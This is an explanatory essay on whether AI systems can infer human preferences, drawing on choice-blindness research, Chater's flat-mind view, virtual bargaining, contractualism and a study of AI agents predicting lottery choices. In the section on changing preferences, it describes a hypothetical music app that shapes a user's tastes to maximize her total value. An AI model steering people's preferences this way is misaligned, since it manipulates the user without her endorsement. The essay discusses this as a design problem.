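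The assistant's assumptions about people affect what it infers from her past bookings, which show that she usually buys refundable tickets. If she cared only about the average cost, this would make sense only if she expected to cancel more than 13% of her trips, since 1 − 100/115 is about 0.13. An assistant that misjudged her attitude to risk in this way might wrongly conclude that her plans are uncertain and put off booking her hotel.

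A person checking the assistant's work might not notice, because the explanation sounds sensible and people also tend to expect others to act rationally. Liu and colleagues propose training separate models, some to match what people expect of others and some to match what people do. A model of what people expect may be better at working out what Ana means by a request, since she probably words it for a listener who expects her to be reasonable. Predicting whether she will keep to a savings plan requires a model of what people do.

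The assistant could correct itself using Ana's record of cancellations, but it would need about 400 trips to distinguish a 10% cancellation rate from a 13% one with reasonable confidence. It would be quicker to ask her whether she expects to cancel or just hates losing the fare.

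## Whether people have stable goals to be inferred

If we ask Ana whether she expects to cancel her trip or just hates losing the fare, we assume that one of these is true of her and that she can say which. Methods for inferring goals similarly assume that people have goals to infer. Even Armstrong and Mindermann, who proved that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's reward function, assumed that the person has one. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), Chater argues that people have no inner store of beliefs and desires to discover.

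His argument has roughly four steps:

1. People can explain behaviour fluently even when there is no mind for the explanation to describe.
2. What people choose, and what they say they want, changes with wording and context.
3. People defend choices they did not make.
4. The best explanation is that people improvise their beliefs and preferences and don't read them from a store.

For the first step, Chater uses Tolstoy's heroine Anna Karenina. Readers can say at once whether she thought her son would be better off without her, although there is no fact about what she thought beyond what Tolstoy wrote. If she were real and had survived, she could answer just as quickly, perhaps by imagining the answer as readers do. Chater can also instantly give reasons for taking the train to London, such as traffic and parking, and he suspects he makes them up in the same way.

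*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence for the second step. For example, people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. Their preferences also depend on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Many psychologists conclude that these are *constructed preferences*, which people form while choosing.

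Chater also compares the mind to vision. According to Blackmore and Troscianko's (2019) review of the book, he builds on experiments in which people miss large changes to a picture if the changes happen during a blink. According to Chater, people can recognize only one face or read one word at a time, even though they feel that they see a whole scene in detail. He thinks the feeling of having a rich inner world is a similar illusion.

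### Choice blindness

The evidence for the third step comes from experiments on *choice blindness*. In the first, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

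Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. They explained the swapped photographs in as much detail, and with as much emotion and confidence, as the photographs they had really chosen. Some mentioned features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others described the face they had originally chosen. One participant praised the woman's smile, although the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn, so that participant must have remembered something about the original face.

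Choice blindness also occurs with food and drink, as well as with faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, swapped jams and teas that people had just chosen. People noticed no more than half of the swaps, even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate how much they agreed with 12 moral statements. A hidden slip of paper then changed two of the statements to their opposites while leaving the ratings the same. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor everyone's email now seemed to have agreed that governments should be permitted to do so. Many people argued for the reversed opinion, and 69% accepted at least one reversal. People with stronger opinions were more likely to object, but people still missed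 31% of reversals when their ratings were the most extreme.

### Noticing a swap without mentioning it

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspected that many participants notice the swap and keep quiet. They had 41 people choose between pairs of colour photographs on a computer, which eight times then showed them the photograph they hadn't chosen. Afterwards, the participants looked at all the pairs again and tried to pick out the ones with swaps. They identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned and rarely picked a pair without one.

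Ten of the participants never mentioned a swap during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the photographs they were shown. Participants' pupils also widened when they saw a wrong photograph, even one they didn't mention, as pupils do when people are surprised.

The results were weaker in a second experiment with black-and-white faces. The 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. The table compares the experiments.

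| Experiment | Options | Noticed at the time | Noticed at the time or identified later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces | 13% | At most 26% |
| Hall et al. | Jams and teas | – | At most a third |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral statements | 41% | 47% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Colour photographs | 56% | 92% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Black-and-white faces | 60% | 72% |

The earlier experimenters also asked about suspicions afterwards, but they didn't test people's memory of each pair. Not mentioning a swap is therefore poor evidence that someone missed it, although the new results don't show that participants in the card-trick experiments noticed as often. People more readily believe that a computer made an error than that someone used sleight of hand, and unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Participants may also have worked out some of the swaps only when they saw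 the pairs again.

This weakens the third step of Chater's argument. Someone who knowingly makes up a reason for the wrong photograph still knows which one they chose, so their answer shows only that people can invent reasons on demand.

### From invented reasons to missing preferences

Participants could still have had preferences even if they had all missed every swap. A driver can invent a reason why her car won't start, and the car still has a fault. People may likewise explain their choices badly because they can't observe what caused them. Chater considers a similar reply, that everyday explanations are wrong in detail but broadly right. He rejects it because he thinks psychologists have repeatedly tried and failed to adjust the common-sense picture of the mind to fit their experiments. The experiments with faces and jams can't settle whether he is right, because his judgment is about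 a whole field of research.

A preference could also be a stable disposition rather than something a person stores. Ana may prefer the farther café just in the sense that she usually goes there when she has the choice and is disappointed when it is closed. Similarly, a glass can be fragile without containing any record of what would break it. The café app could then correctly infer where Ana would like to go even if Chater is right that she has no inner list of favourite cafés.

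Beliefs raise the same issue. Nautilus' *Many of Our Beliefs Are Unconscious*, a reply to Chater, considers a person's belief that eggplant is a food before it comes to mind. This seems to be an unconscious belief stored in memory. Chater accepts that people keep traces of earlier thoughts but denies that these traces are beliefs, so the disagreement is partly about what to call them.

A stable disposition can also produce unstable choices. Suppose one jam is always worth 0.5 more to Ana than another, and she chooses by the softmax rule with k = 1. She will pick the jam she prefers 62% of the time, so on two days she will make the same choice only 53% of the time. If the difference were 3, she would make the same choice about 91% of the time. People who are nearly indifferent will therefore look as if they have no preferences. Most choice-blindness experiments ask about things that hardly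 matter to the participants.

When choices matter more, people seem more consistent. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children chose between familiar brands of chocolate and noticed about 85% of the time when their choice was swapped. In the Argentine study *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, people noticed only 40% of the changes to their answers about politics, but nobody who had started with a preferred presidential candidate switched to another. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people often keep a goal while changing how they pursue it, and that abstract values such as security and benevolence are relatively persistent.

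Random variation can't explain the medical example, though, because the wording moves most people in the same direction. One could say that Ana has a stable disposition to accept a treatment when she hears its survival rate and to refuse it when she hears its death rate. A doctor could use that disposition to predict her answer, but not to work out which treatment she wants. The most serious difficulty that Chater's evidence raises for inferring goals is that behaviour can be regular without reflecting anything that deserves to be called a goal.

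### How improvised choices can be coherent

Chater helped develop rational analysis, which explains thought as a good fit for the tasks it performs. Surprisingly, he also considers people's beliefs and desires a fiction. The two views are compatible if something other than stored preferences makes behaviour coherent.

People's choices may be consistent because they follow precedent, not because they have stable goals. Chater compares the mind to a judge who decides each new case by looking back at earlier ones and reinterpreting them. When Ana leaves the office for coffee, she remembers going to the farther café last week and makes a choice that fits. After forty such days, she may look just like someone with a strong, stable preference, and a rational model could describe her behaviour well.

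The two explanations predict different behavior after an accidental choice. Suppose Ana first went to the farther café because the nearer one was closed for repairs. When the nearer one reopens, she may keep going to the farther one if she is following precedent, but she should go back if she has always preferred the nearer one's coffee. Choice-blindness experiments create accidents of this kind, because a participant who accepts the wrong photograph now has a precedent for a choice they never made. Some studies found that people later came to prefer the option they had wrongly accepted, but others did not. Grassi and colleagues think that the people who came to prefer it may have changed their minds and partly forgotten their original choice.

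Other people can also make someone more coherent. In his 2025 encyclopedia entry, Chater suggests that at least some rationality emerges from argument, debate and experiment among many people, as in science and law. Logic and probability theory may be products of this process rather than mechanisms built into each mind. Mike Oaksford develops a related idea in *Social Rationality and Human Reasoning*, drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom. He tries to reconcile the flat mind with rationality by applying the rules of logic and probability to people's dealings with each other. For example, if Ana tells a colleague that a café closes on Mondays and then suggests meeting there on Monday, the colleague will point out the inconsistency. Her beliefs didn't have to be consistent before the conversation, but now she has to give one up.

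These ideas make it more plausible that an improvising mind could behave rationally, but they also make the flat mind less radical than it sounds. Such a mind needs memories of past choices, as a judge needs records of earlier cases. If Ana's memories reliably lead her to the same café, for many purposes it makes little difference whether those memories are a preference or only cause her to act as if she had one.

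### Virtual bargaining

People also coordinate without discussing what to do. Chater, Hossam Zeitoun and Tigran Melkonyan explain this with *virtual bargaining*, in which people work out what they would agree to if they could negotiate, then act as if they had agreed to it.

Suppose Ana and her colleague have arranged to have lunch but forgot to say where, and neither can reach the other. Each number shows how much a person would value the result, and missing each other is worth nothing to either:

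| | Colleague goes to the nearer café | Colleague goes to the farther café |
|---|---|---|
| Ana goes to the nearer café | Ana 3, colleague 1 | Ana 0, colleague 0 |
| Ana goes to the farther café | Ana 0, colleague 0 | Ana 2, colleague 4 |

Each of them should go wherever the other goes, but that doesn't tell them which café to choose, because if they met at either one, neither would have done better by going elsewhere. If they could talk, they would probably settle on the farther café, because Ana would give up only 1 and her colleague would gain 3. The product of their two values is also higher there, 8 compared with 3. Under John Nash's theory of bargaining, they would choose the option with the highest product when failing to agree is worth zero to both. If both can see this, they can meet there without talking.

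Virtual bargaining works less well when the agreement isn't obvious. If one café were worth 3 to the first person and 2 to the second, and the other were worth 2 to the first and 3 to the second, neither person could tell which café they would agree on. They might then follow precedent and go where they met last time.

Ana walks past the nearer café to the farther one, just as she did at the start, but now she would rather have eaten at the nearer one. An app that tracks only her route will infer the wrong preference because its model leaves out her colleague.

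### Agreements as a guide for AI

Sydney Levine, Chater and colleagues extended this idea to morality in 2024 with *resource-rational contractualism*. Under contractualism, whether an action is right depends on whether the people it affects could agree to it. Because real negotiation takes time, Levine and colleagues propose that people approximate its result with quicker methods, such as following a rule or imagining what others would accept.

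For example, the usual rule in a café queue is to wait your turn. Someone who only needs a spoon might still go to the front, because the people waiting would each lose only a few seconds and might want to do the same another day. This doesn't need a formal discussion, but if the café wanted to close the counter to everyone without an app, it would make more sense to ask the customers.

In 2025 Levine and other colleagues proposed that AI systems should also approximate the agreements that the affected people would reach, and put more effort into this when more is at stake. An AI assistant that schedules meetings could follow the office's usual rule about lunch hours, but check with people before moving a meeting to a Sunday.

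This approach still requires a system to know something about what people want. To predict an agreement between Ana and her colleague, it needs some estimate of what each would accept. If people form their preferences while they negotiate, an imagined negotiation may end differently from a real one. The approach does give the system a reason to stop and ask, whereas a system that simply maximizes its estimate of Ana's preferences has no such reason unless someone builds one in.

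### The case against aligning AI with preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan, who led the work on SIPS, has since questioned whether preferences are the right target at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, identify four assumptions behind much of the research on making AI systems act in accordance with human values:

- People approximately maximize a utility function that represents their preferences.
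- Rational agents, including AI systems, should maximize expected utility.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenge all four. Better models of human error, such as resource-rational ones, could only partly help with the first. They argue that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and values that they may be unable to measure on one scale.

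Suppose Ana has to choose between a job near her mother and a better-paid one far away. Last month she skipped a Sunday visit to earn €80. A system that assumes she values everything on a single scale could infer that a visit is worth less than €80 to her, that 50 visits a year are worth less than €4,000, and that she should move for a raise of that size. But she may never have weighed her mother against money in general. She will have to decide how much each matters when she thinks about the job, and her choice that Sunday is a poor guide to what she will decide.

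Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. For instance, a good travel assistant might confirm before buying a nonrefundable ticket, which it can do even if the user has no settled attitude to risk.

Such standards will often refer to preferences. For example, a good travel assistant should also book the kind of seat Ana likes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly accept this, and they still consider learning a reward function suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Their arguments are deliberately broad and brief, and they describe the paper as a critical review and research agenda, not a decisive case for any one claim. The paper is more convincing about the limits of preferences than about how people who disagree would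 settle on the standards to replace preferences.

### Preferences that change through interaction

If people form preferences partly by acting and choosing, an AI system can change what they want. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose that designers model how each of a system's actions affects both the world and the person's preferences.

Suppose a music app can play Ana jazz, which she values at 5 a week, or dance music, which she values at 4. Each week of dance music raises its value to her by 0.5, while the value of jazz stays the same. Over ten weeks, jazz gives her 50 and dance music gives her 62.5. An app that maximizes the total will play dance music from the start, although Ana would ask for jazz today and would be glad only later that the app chose dance music.

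We can't judge whether the app acted well by asking if it satisfied Ana's preferences, because her earlier and later preferences conflict. Kanwal and Tran suggest further tests, including whether she endorses the change on reflection, whether it rests on accurate information and whether it leaves her more able to act for herself. The first test is hard to apply because the app may have influenced Ana by the time she reflects. Giving a system the job of managing how people's values develop also carries some danger. A system that tries to protect Ana's future preferences needs a view of which ones she ought to have, and acting on a mistaken view could harm her more than a bad playlist would.

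### Inference as a useful approximation

Preference inference can still be useful. Ana's app can recommend good cafés if her choices next month resemble last month's, whether the similarity comes from a stored preference, a disposition or precedent. Such inference is most likely to work for familiar choices in a steady setting, where mistakes do little harm and Ana can correct them.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well people's preferences can be inferred from their choices, and whether people would do better to explain what they want. Adults in the United States each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their own choices while writing. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. Part of their pay could depend on what the agents chose,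 so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

For each of the 267 people in the analysis, Ellis and Huang set up two agents based on Claude Opus 4.5. They gave one agent the person's first 13 choices and the other only the instructions. They then checked how often each agent's choices in the new problems matched the person's.

| Method | Match with the person's new choices |
|---|---|
| AI agent with no information about the person | 65% |
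| AI agent with the person's written instructions | 71% |
| AI agent with a description that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| AI agent with the person's 13 choices | 74% |
| Expected-utility model fitted to the person's 13 choices | 75% |

The expected-utility model provides the best evidence here that inferring preferences works as an approximation. It describes each person by a fixed attitude to risk, plus some noise, and it did about as well as the AI agent when given the same choices. Information about the individual added roughly ten percentage points, so people's attitudes to risk carried over from one set of problems to the next. But this is only modest stability, over a session that averaged 27 minutes.

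The agent that saw choices beat the agent that saw instructions by three percentage points, or about 0.4 of a question out of 13. Two well-chosen examples were enough to match the instructions. Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mainly to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words, because AI-written descriptions did almost as well as the choices themselves. This fits the idea that people have dispositions they can't easily report. It also fits the idea that participants were following precedent, since they had just made 13 similar choices when they faced the new ones.

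People varied widely around this average. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, and the two methods tied for the rest. The advantage of choices was larger for people who more often showed the pattern seen in Allais's lotteries, a pattern no expected-utility model allows. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. When one agent was better, only 56% picked it to choose for them, which isn't reliably more than half. The main results were similar with GPT-5.4.

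The test favours choices over instructions in one respect, because it scores both agents by how well they predict more choices of the same kind. Lotteries with small prizes also give people little reason to regret what they chose. If Ana tells an assistant not to order biscuits and then eats one whenever she passes the plate, this scoring method would count her instruction as the mistake. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when people are prone to temptation, it may be unclear whether their instructions or their choices reflect their true preferences. An assistant with access to both would still have to decide how to act. When the instructions and choices pointed to different lotteries, an agent given both followed the instructions 67% of the time if it was based on Claude and 49% if it was based on GPT-5.4.
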